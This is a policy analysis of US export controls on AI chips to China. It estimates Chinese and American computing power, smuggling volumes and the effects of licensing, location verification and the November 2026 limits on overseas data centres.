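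The reopening of H200 sales in January 2026 was a partial test of this argument. Orders stalled, and CSIS reports that Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". By June, Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in their home market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Sceptics of the restrictions can say that China had already learned from the earlier ones not to rely on American supply. According to Geopolitical Monitor, uncertainty over the new licences added to the problem, since a firm can't plan a data centre around chips that may be refused next year. But Beijing's role in discouraging purchases suggests that a Chinese government determined to end its dependence on American chips could have limited Nvidia's sales whatever Washington did.

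A government gains nothing from another country's dependence unless it exploits that dependence or threatens to. So even if every use of the controls weakens them, the government still has to decide when to use them. Patel argues for using them now because he thinks the next few years are critical. Anthropic had just built Mythos, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, and was withholding it while American companies repaired their systems. Patel thinks it was fortunate that an American company built such a model first. Someone who expects the decisive period to come in fifteen years should be much more reluctant to use up the leverage today.

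### Four earlier restrictions

The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses it to argue that such controls weaken with time. Officials kept adding to the list, partly because civilian and military technology overlap. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled, because using them prepared Soviet society for advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and annoyed the allies. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

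CoCom may still have delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. He was judging his own programme, however. Soon afterwards, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. A Hoover Institution paper cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found no "substantial evidence" in historical studies that the controls had a significant effect on Soviet technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) concludes more generally that export controls have had little long-run success in stopping technology from spreading.

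CoCom, though, fits poorly with the claim that a ban builds up a rival. Soviet electronics firms had a captive market for four decades and never became competitive. *Hard Then, Harder Now* blames the Soviet economy, which could not absorb or commercialise even the technology it obtained, and argues that Chinese firms are far better at both. That is plausible, but it means a protected market is not enough by itself to make firms competitive.

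American satellite controls are a better example of restrictions that hurt the country imposing them. After two American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of military goods. From March 1999, even a sale to a close ally needed the kind of licence used for weapons. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007. American manufacturers lost market share, though they would have lost some of it anyway because of a slump in the satellite business and stronger European competition. In 2013 Congress let the president move most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list, but it kept the ban on sales to China.

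The firms that gained were European firms that already had the skills and needed only customers. The United States now tries to prevent this through the foreign direct product rule and by getting its allies to join its controls. The American Action Forum reports that the United States accounts for only 41% of the value added in chipmaking tools, but 89% together with Europe and Japan. If Washington restricted tools alone, it would therefore risk repeating what happened with satellites.

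Japan's dispute with South Korea allows an unusually clean comparison between a material that was easier to replace and one that was harder. In July 2019, during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three materials, including hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches silicon, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits. Korean companies could already make hydrogen fluoride but had struggled to sell the purest grades to Samsung and SK Hynix. The restrictions made both companies eager to try Korean suppliers, and Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Advanced photoresist was much harder to make, so Korea continued to get most of it from Japanese companies, in part through a joint venture in Belgium. Japan lifted the restrictions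 in March 2023, but its hydrogen fluoride makers did not automatically regain their old customers.

This fits the sceptics' argument once the condition about spare capacity is added. The same restriction, imposed on both materials on the same day, led to a substitute for the one local firms could already make but did much less to replace the one they couldn't.

In 2010, China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Shipments to Japan stopped that September after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still dispute how completely shipments stopped. By the following summer, prices were several times higher. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian producer, and an American mine reopened. By the end of the decade, China's share of mining had fallen to around 60%.

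But prices collapsed again after the panic, and the owner of the American mine went bankrupt in 2015. China kept most of the processing, and when it restricted rare earths again in 2025, carmakers abroad had to stop some production lines. A restriction can therefore remain dangerous long after it has lost some of its power. The bankruptcy also shows that renewed imports can ruin a new producer unless its government keeps them out or covers its losses, as China seems willing to do for its chipmakers.

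### What the success rates of sanctions measure

Sceptics sometimes add that economic sanctions usually fail. The standard count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, whose third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the sender's goal and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores. It counts a result of 9 or more as a success, and 34% of the episodes qualified.

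The political scientist Robert Pape thought this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes among the previous edition's 115 episodes and accepted only five. He found that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, the target had not conceded in eight, six were trade disputes rather than sanctions for political ends, and three were too unclear to judge. His count would cut the success rate from 35% to about 4%.

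The two sides disagree mainly about what persuaded a target to give in. Chip controls don't ask China to give in, so neither rate applies to them directly. A control that kept Chinese developers two years behind would count as a failure for Pape if Beijing conceded nothing, even if it achieved its purpose. Hufbauer and colleagues have a category for weakening a rival's military power, which is closer to the aim of chip controls. They counted nine successes in 29 episodes, or 31%, but 29 episodes are too few for a precise estimate.

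### Whether China would have done it anyway

Those who favour the controls reply, as the Asia Society essay does, that China's ambition to make its own chips predates the controls. Its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for self-reliance in semiconductors and other technologies in 2015, before the first Trump administration restricted ZTE and Huawei. The ambition also goes well beyond chips. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them and finds that by 2025 the patents were more likely to rest on research from China than from any other country.

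China was already aiming to make more of its own chips before the controls began. It wanted domestic chips to meet 70% of its needs by the end of 2025, but reached about 30%. Before the controls, its factories kept choosing foreign tools despite the plan. The sceptics need only claim that the controls sped up China's progress by changing those choices. The toolmakers' sales fit that claim well but do not prove it, because Chinese tools were also improving and the government was pressing factories harder to buy them.

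If the controls did change customers' habits, lifting the controls now would not necessarily reverse that change. Huang says it is not too late for Nvidia to compete in China, but Beijing would have to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, and those companies would have to believe that the next US administration would not cut them off again.

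## How much computing power chip controls have kept from China

Measuring what the controls have achieved requires adding up the AI chips that Chinese companies make, import under American licence and buy from smugglers, then comparing the total with American supply. All of these figures are uncertain, and the estimates use different units.

### One unit for all the chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP) states its main estimates in B300-equivalents, while Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, uses H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on the bit length of the numbers being processed. According to IFP, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a B300 performs 5,000 trillion, so a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s. But the B300 can also perform 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. TPP multiplies trillions of operations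 a second by bit length, using whichever mode gives the highest score. The B300 scores 60,000 (15,000 × 4) and the H100 scores 15,800, which makes a B300 equal to about 3.8 H100s, but only for developers who can use the 4-bit mode. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet using 4-bit operations to speed up training.

The estimates below are in H100-equivalents. American output is given as a range, from a low figure based on the 8-bit rate to a high figure based on TPP. Chinese output does not need two figures, because IFP treats 8 bits as the shortest number format on Huawei's Ascend chips, as on the H100.

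### What Chinese factories make

Analysts mostly estimate Huawei's output from what China's factories could produce, without direct evidence of how many chips they finish. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) collected such estimates and converted them by total processing performance (TPP). The estimates for Huawei's 2026 output range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 235,000 to 605,000 H100-equivalents. IFP expected US firms to make 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or 17 million to 26 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, Huawei would produce about 1% to 3.5% as much computing power as the US firms.

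The forecasters disagree even about whether Huawei's output would rise in 2026. SemiAnalysis had the highest estimate for 2025 but expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut output by more than half the next year. Bloomberg expected output to grow by about two thirds.

McGuire took each chip's performance from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps and multiplied it by the number he assumed each company would make. For Nvidia, he started from Huang's statement that it would make four to five million chips in 2025 and added 50% a year, reaching 6.75 million in 2026. His first case for Huawei follows the highest public estimates and reaches a million chips in 2026. His second assumes two million, half 910Cs and half the newer 950s. Even in the second case, Huawei makes only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 (5% in another passage of the same article) and 2% in 2027.

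The two sets of percentages are closer than the quantities they are based on. IFP puts the 910C at about 76% of the H100's processing power on paper, and the 950s lower. Two million of these chips would therefore supply at most 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is still two and a half times IFP's upper figure for Huawei. McGuire's percentage stays low because he also assumes that Nvidia makes far more. Huawei is far behind on both sets of assumptions, but they differ widely on how much computing power it adds to China's supply.

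Newer reports support the higher numbers for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* says Huawei shipped more than 812,000 AI chips in 2025, slightly more than McGuire assumed in his generous case. If all were 910Cs, they would supply about 617,000 H100-equivalents, though some were probably weaker. For 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a target of roughly 750,000 units of the 950PR, a version of the 950, which would supply at most 570,000 H100-equivalents. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* gives a lower figure of 390,000, an average of several 2026 estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

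Huawei may not have enough Chinese-made memory to reach even these numbers. IFP calculated that the high-bandwidth memory China could make in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 910Cs, or about 210,000 H100-equivalents. To make more, Huawei would need foreign memory that it had stockpiled or obtained despite the controls. In every known teardown of Huawei's AI chips up to October 2025, analysts found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Some of the estimated Chinese output may therefore be chips assembled from foreign parts that Huawei acquired earlier.

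### Why Chinese makers can hold two fifths of their home market

Kumar and Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs* that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. Fortune put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in May 2025 at 50%, so the domestic share could have been as high as half. These figures are compatible with Huawei making a few per cent as much as American firms, because market share compares Chinese companies' sales with all sales in China. IFP and McGuire instead compare Huawei's output with American output, most of which goes to buyers outside China.

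The difference matters because a ban can raise Chinese companies' share of the domestic market even if they make no more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies sell 400,000 chips in China and foreign companies sell 600,000, so the Chinese share is 40%. If a ban cuts foreign sales to 200,000 and Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises to 67%, but the country gets 40% fewer chips.

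Some of the increase reflects real growth, however. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. Huawei's reported shipments for 2025 are four times as high. But counting chips sold can mislead, since an Nvidia H20 has only 15% of an H100's processing power.

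### Approved, shipped and installed

A licence permits a sale, but the chips add to China's computing power only once they are shipped and installed. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved about 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Licensing records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export-control law to publish these in November.

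According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having alleged links to the Chinese military. The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. If nearly all the chips were H200s, they would supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than the upper forecast IFP cites for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

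The approvals also came close to the legal maximum, which is half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, three quarters of them for use in the United States. Half of the US chips would be about 787,500. After adding AMD's chips and a margin for error, IFP put the limit between 817,000 and one million. Kumar and Sahu report a separate limit of 75,000 H200s for each of ten approved companies. Tencent's 150,000 chips would exceed that limit unless half of them were AMD chips or it was looser than reported.

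For months, the approvals led to no sales. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. According to IFP, Nvidia made about 250,000 more by early March, then halted production while it waited for Beijing to allow the imports. In mid-March, Huang said that Chinese approvals had come through and production was restarting. But on 22 April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them. Feith (2026), an advocate of stricter controls, also told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that none had arrived as of April.

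Nvidia's statement in November that it had stopped selling H200s under licence suggests that it had sold some by then. Tom's Hardware also describes the chip's "long, slow return". But Korea JoongAng Daily reported in November that it was still unclear how many of the approved chips had reached China. Nvidia's total revenue is little help, because even 100,000 H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 would bring in $2.7 billion, about 2% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter. Deliveries could be anywhere from a token number to the full 879,000, or more if the Commerce Department approved further sales after May. The number of chips running will be lower, since buyers have to build servers around them and find space and power.

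The H200s that Nvidia made for China may have reduced American supply even though none had reached a Chinese buyer by late April. An H200 contains six stacks of a type of memory that Nvidia also uses in its newer B200, which needs eight. If suppliers could not make more of that memory, each H200 would take the place of three quarters of a B200. In that case, by IFP's figures for the two chips, making 250,000 H200s could have deprived American customers of about 430,000 H100-equivalents. This upper limit assumes that all the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s for American use.

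### What smugglers have brought in

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants, including company co-founder Wally Liaw, sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them to China through brokers. The front company could not have stored or used that many servers itself. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Kumar and Sahu report that in May 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors searched 12 sites and detained three people suspected of using forged documents to smuggle Super Micro servers.

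Megaspeed's case is different because Singaporean companies could buy advanced chips for their own data centres without a licence, according to Reuters. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's records of the company's sites showed about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips could be in China, or the records could be incomplete. Washington put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on the trade blacklist in November 2026.

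The trade in restricted chips seems to have continued despite enforcement and publicity. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of the total. It lists a dozen cases from indictments and investigative journalism, involving about 280,000 H100-equivalents in total. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nine tenths of the known total comes from two sets of allegations that nobody has yet proved in court.

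To estimate the full amount, Epoch had to guess how many of these chips reached China and what share of smuggling is detected. It assumed that journalists and the authorities detect between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends heavily on the detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be less than 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%.

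Epoch made a second estimate using the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024, reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers, some of whom handled dozens of chips a month while others described deals for thousands of chips. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by a range of annual sales and added an allowance for chips that don't go through these sellers. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases.

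Combining two methods, Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025 alone. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000, is well within that range. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on an estimate by CNAS that Epoch also used. Epoch's two methods also overlap, since they partly rely on reports about the same chips. Still, the known cases alone are large enough to make very low totals implausible.

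Smuggling makes a big difference because China's legal supply is so small. IFP projects that if no American chips are exported or smuggled to China in 2026, the United States will get 31 times as much new computing power as China. If smugglers divert 4% of American chips, the ratio falls to about 11. Those chips would equal about a million H100s, measured by total processing performance (TPP), compared with about 630,000 from all of China's own chipmakers. The 4% is an assumption, but Epoch's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is about 5% of what US firms made that year, measured by 8-bit speed.

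### China's supply compared with America's

The table combines these estimates and assumes that China's other chip designers together make half as much as Huawei, as the research firm Bernstein estimated for 2025. The legal imports it counts are H20s for 2025 and, for 2026, anywhere from no H200s to every chip approved by May.

| H100-equivalents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 150,000–550,000 | 235,000–605,000 |
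| Other Chinese designers | 75,000–275,000 | 120,000–300,000 |
| Legal imports | about 70,000 | 0–880,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 190,000–1.3 million | not estimated |
| All US firms' output | 9–14 million | 17–26 million |

IFP assumes that Chinese companies will make about 630,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If they do, and smuggling continues at Epoch's median rate for 2025, China will get about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if no H200s arrive and about 2 million if all the approved ones do. These totals are between 4% and 11% of what US firms make, not counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

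China's position looks better when one counts all the chips it already has. Epoch's figures imply that it had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8–9% of the world total. Some of these are H20s and other chips that Nvidia sold legally before the US tightened the rules. Even so, the whole country had roughly as much computing power as OpenAI, which had about two million H200-equivalents online at the time, according to estimates cited by IFP.

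Estimating how much computing power the controls have withheld requires a guess about what China would otherwise have bought. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. IFP attributes 63% of American output to Nvidia, and that share would be 11 to 16 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If China still took 20 to 25% of Nvidia's output, it would get 2.2 to 4.1 million.

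This total should exclude the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Washington was willing to license and the roughly 480,000 that smugglers might deliver. That leaves between 0.8 million and 2.7 million that American controls on chip sales kept out of China in one year. Beijing, not Washington, kept out whatever part of the licensed 880,000 it refused.

That would be a large effect on a country getting one or two million by other routes, but the estimate is rough. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, so China might not have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales even without the controls. But McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips. If smuggling is at the top of Epoch's range, the lower estimate falls almost to zero. The calculation also leaves out the controls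 on chipmaking tools and memory, without which Chinese factories would probably make more chips.

### How a reply time shows where a chip is

Better information about where chips end up would narrow the widest ranges in these estimates. Satellite positioning is a poor way to get it, because the signals often cannot pass through a data centre's walls and a smuggler can fake them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet and measures how long it takes to receive a reply that proves the chip's identity.

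Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. They have to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

200 km × milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply in 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion and indirect cable routes can make a nearby chip seem more distant, but nothing can make the signal arrive sooner than the distance allows. Because part of the route could be a radio link, a very cautious regulator would use the speed of light in empty space, which raises the limit to about 1,500 kilometres.

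A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, could reply to that server in as little as 3 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26. If a chip that is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur replies in 8 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. A reply in 30 milliseconds does not prove that it is in Shenzhen, since the network might be slow. The check can therefore clear chips that are where they should be, but an investigator has to follow up the others. It also needs servers close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so only a very fast reply to a nearby server would show that a chip meant to be there was still in Vietnam.

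A smuggler can keep a chip offline to avoid location checks, but if somebody was expecting a reply, the silence would cast suspicion on the company that bought the chip. If Megaspeed's processors had been answering these checks, Nvidia could have seen which ones had stopped responding or moved. But IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the checks reveal little before chips are installed, while they are in transit or in a warehouse. Someone who copied a chip's secret key could also answer from another place. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia passes even if its only user is in Beijing.

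In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged location verification methods on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It found that the most robust and feasible system would combine these timed messages with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections alone would become more expensive as the number of chips grew. CSET concluded that the combined system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also found significant shortcomings, which it thought had received too little attention in the debate.

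CSET is less optimistic about the cost than IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This may be partly because CSET has a larger system in mind. It wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip company checking its own customers would have a conflict of interest. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, so that the record survives when chips change hands.

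### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include periodic location checks through a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

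The bill leaves the choice of technology open, according to CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill. Operators of data centres with no internet connection, for example, could rely on periodic audits. CSET recommends a similarly flexible first stage, in which companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one.

Nvidia's objections have focused on back doors, kill switches and spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as "requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop the chip working outside a permitted area. A company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

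Nvidia already offers optional location software that it could build on. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Congress might include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Because the act would require chips to have location-verification mechanisms before export, it would do much more to catch future smuggling than to find chips already in China.

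## What the November 2026 limits on overseas data centres have done so far

The US rule on overseas data centres is the clearest recent test of whether withholding rented computing power gives a government leverage, but it is only weeks old. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most of the effects so far therefore involve new contracts and new shipments. Any estimate of how large the effect will eventually be is still a forecast.

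### How ChinaTalk arrives at six months

In the most detailed forecast, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that the rule will add about six months to the American lead in computing power. It calculates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of all the AI computing power available to them. Rented chips make up a third of the computing power that could train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

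The share is higher for advanced training because ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, and overseas data centres rent out much larger clusters than Chinese companies build from domestic chips. Smuggled chips may also be hard to use for advanced training because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pointed out in April, Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

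According to that earlier article, rented chips were probably of little use for large-scale training, because signals take time to travel between China and a distant data centre. This objection looks weak, because the constant exchange of results during training happens inside the data centre. The developer in Beijing mainly has to send in data and collect the finished model.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of Chinese companies' models for traces of the hardware used to train them. He found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4, Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. The traces cannot show whether the chips were rented overseas or smuggled into China, and they do not show that Nvidia's chips did all the training.

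ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays Chinese companies in getting a given amount of computing power. If they would have reached that amount in March, but the rule makes them wait until June, the delay is three months. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop a little over half of the renting to cause a six-month delay.

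How much renting the rule stops depends on the share it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how often evasion succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule covers 95% of rented computing power, BIS refuses licences for 80% of that, and a quarter of what it refuses continues through front companies. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 57%, of rented computing power, and the delay is about six months. If BIS refused only 40%, the delay would be about three months.

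ChinaTalk attributes about half the spread in its results to uncertainty over this proportion. It thinks the rule covers nearly all the known large rented clusters. These clusters are also close together, which should help enforcement. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

The exemption for recommender systems could put much of this outside the rule. DayOne, a Singapore company that runs the two largest of those sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance does need chips to recommend videos. If BIS accepted a claim that most of ByteDance's chips in Johor were used only for that, a large part of China's rented computing power would need no licence.

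### Why estimates of the rented share differ

IFP published a projection in October 2026, a month before the rule. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* repeats the figures from the South China Morning Post. The table compares them with ChinaTalk's two estimates.

| Estimate | Rented, in H100-equivalents | China's total, including rented | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | Over a third |
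| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |
| IFP, for 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell because its estimate of the total roughly doubled, while the rented amount rose only slightly. Chinese companies gained chips between April and November, but ChinaTalk had also built a new model, so not all of the increase came from new hardware. A higher estimate of smuggling would not explain the fall, because replacing the 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in the April total with Epoch AI's 660,000 lowers the rented share only from 36% to 34%.

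IFP and ChinaTalk agree that rented computing power's present share is about a fifth. IFP's figure of a third is a projection for late 2027. It expected rented computing power to nearly triple in the preceding year and everything else to grow by two thirds. IFP made the projection before the rule, so it shows roughly what the rule might prevent.

ChinaTalk and IFP agree on shares but differ on quantities. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has about 4.8 million H100-equivalents of its own, compared with IFP's 3.6 million. IFP's figure fits better with Epoch's estimate of 1.9 million at the end of 2025, since China probably added between one and two million during 2026.

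Nobody has measured the rented amount directly. For its April estimate, ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, the largest being a cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor. It added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, then drew values from these ranges 200,000 times. The results ran from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be between a quarter and a half of the April total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wider range, 670,000 to 9 million, though it considers the lower figure much more likely.

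### Checking the delay with a formula

A simple calculation can test whether six months is reasonable. Suppose China's computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the rule removes a share *s* of it at once. What remains is 1 − *s* of the original amount, which has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to make up the loss. The time this takes is:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

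If Chinese companies lose a third of their advanced computing power, the remaining two thirds must grow by half to make up the loss. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, that takes 12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.5), or 5.3 months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The right growth factor is uncertain. IFP's projection implies about 1.9 for China's total in 2027, while McGuire's figure for the world's leading training runs is 4.2. The table shows the delay in months for growth factors of 1.9, 2.5 and 4.2, assuming rented chips make up a third of the advanced total.

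| Yearly growth factor | Rule stops all renting | Three quarters | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Fast growth shortens the delay because new chips replace the lost ones sooner, but at any given moment Chinese companies still have a third less computing power than they would have had.

The formula gives a delay of five months if enforcement is complete, whereas ChinaTalk estimates six months from stopping just over half of the renting. The difference probably comes mostly from timing. The formula uses today's rented share, but ChinaTalk's estimate is for the end of 2028, when the share might have been much larger without the rule. IFP's projection gives an idea of how much this matters. China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, or 6.0 million without rented chips.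 If the smaller stock kept growing by two thirds a year, it would take another nine months to reach 8.8 million.

A delay of several months is therefore plausible, but most of it would come from preventing future growth in renting. If Chinese companies were going to rent less anyway, for example because Malaysia ran short of electricity or they had enough domestic chips, the rule would achieve less than ChinaTalk expects.

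A six-month delay in computing power would probably delay Chinese models by less than six months. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a sixteenfold gap is equivalent to a lag of about three years. If further delays affected models in the same proportion, a six-month delay in computing power would set Chinese models back by only about one month. This is a crude guess, and the proportion could change. Chinese developers have kept up partly by distilling American models, so a chip shortage will slow them more if American companies manage to stop this.

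### What Chinese companies have told investors

On 18 November Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He expected it to affect the training timelines for the next versions of Tencent's models. A day later Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but said it was still assessing the consequences.

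These statements deserve some weight because executives can get into trouble for misleading investors, and few like to announce a setback. But Lau was making a prediction the day before the rule took effect. Saying that the rule hurt "everyone" also reassured shareholders that Tencent was not falling behind its Chinese competitors.

In early November, before the rule existed, Oracle cancelled a five-year lease that would reportedly have given Tencent 100,000 chips, after US officials had expressed concern. That cancellation was many times larger than any since the rule.

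### What unnamed sources say about new deals

Within days of the rule's publication, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia. This is the best-documented effect on a single developer. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) credits the story to The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the money in advance, when 15% is typical, so it evidently wanted the chips. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot also suspended talks on other deals.

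This is fairly good evidence that the rule changed a developer's plans, although Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the deal. At $2 an hour for each chip, the $150 million contract would cover about 8,600 H100s for a year, less than 1% of what Chinese companies already rent.

Lenders also seem to be reconsidering. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to borrow money for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use. A Wall Street Journal report republished in Hindustan Times cites one unnamed person who said bankers were reassessing the loan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* cites a Financial Times report that banks had already stopped about $500 million of credit. The two newspapers may have spoken to the same people. Aolani said only that it was working to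 remain compliant.

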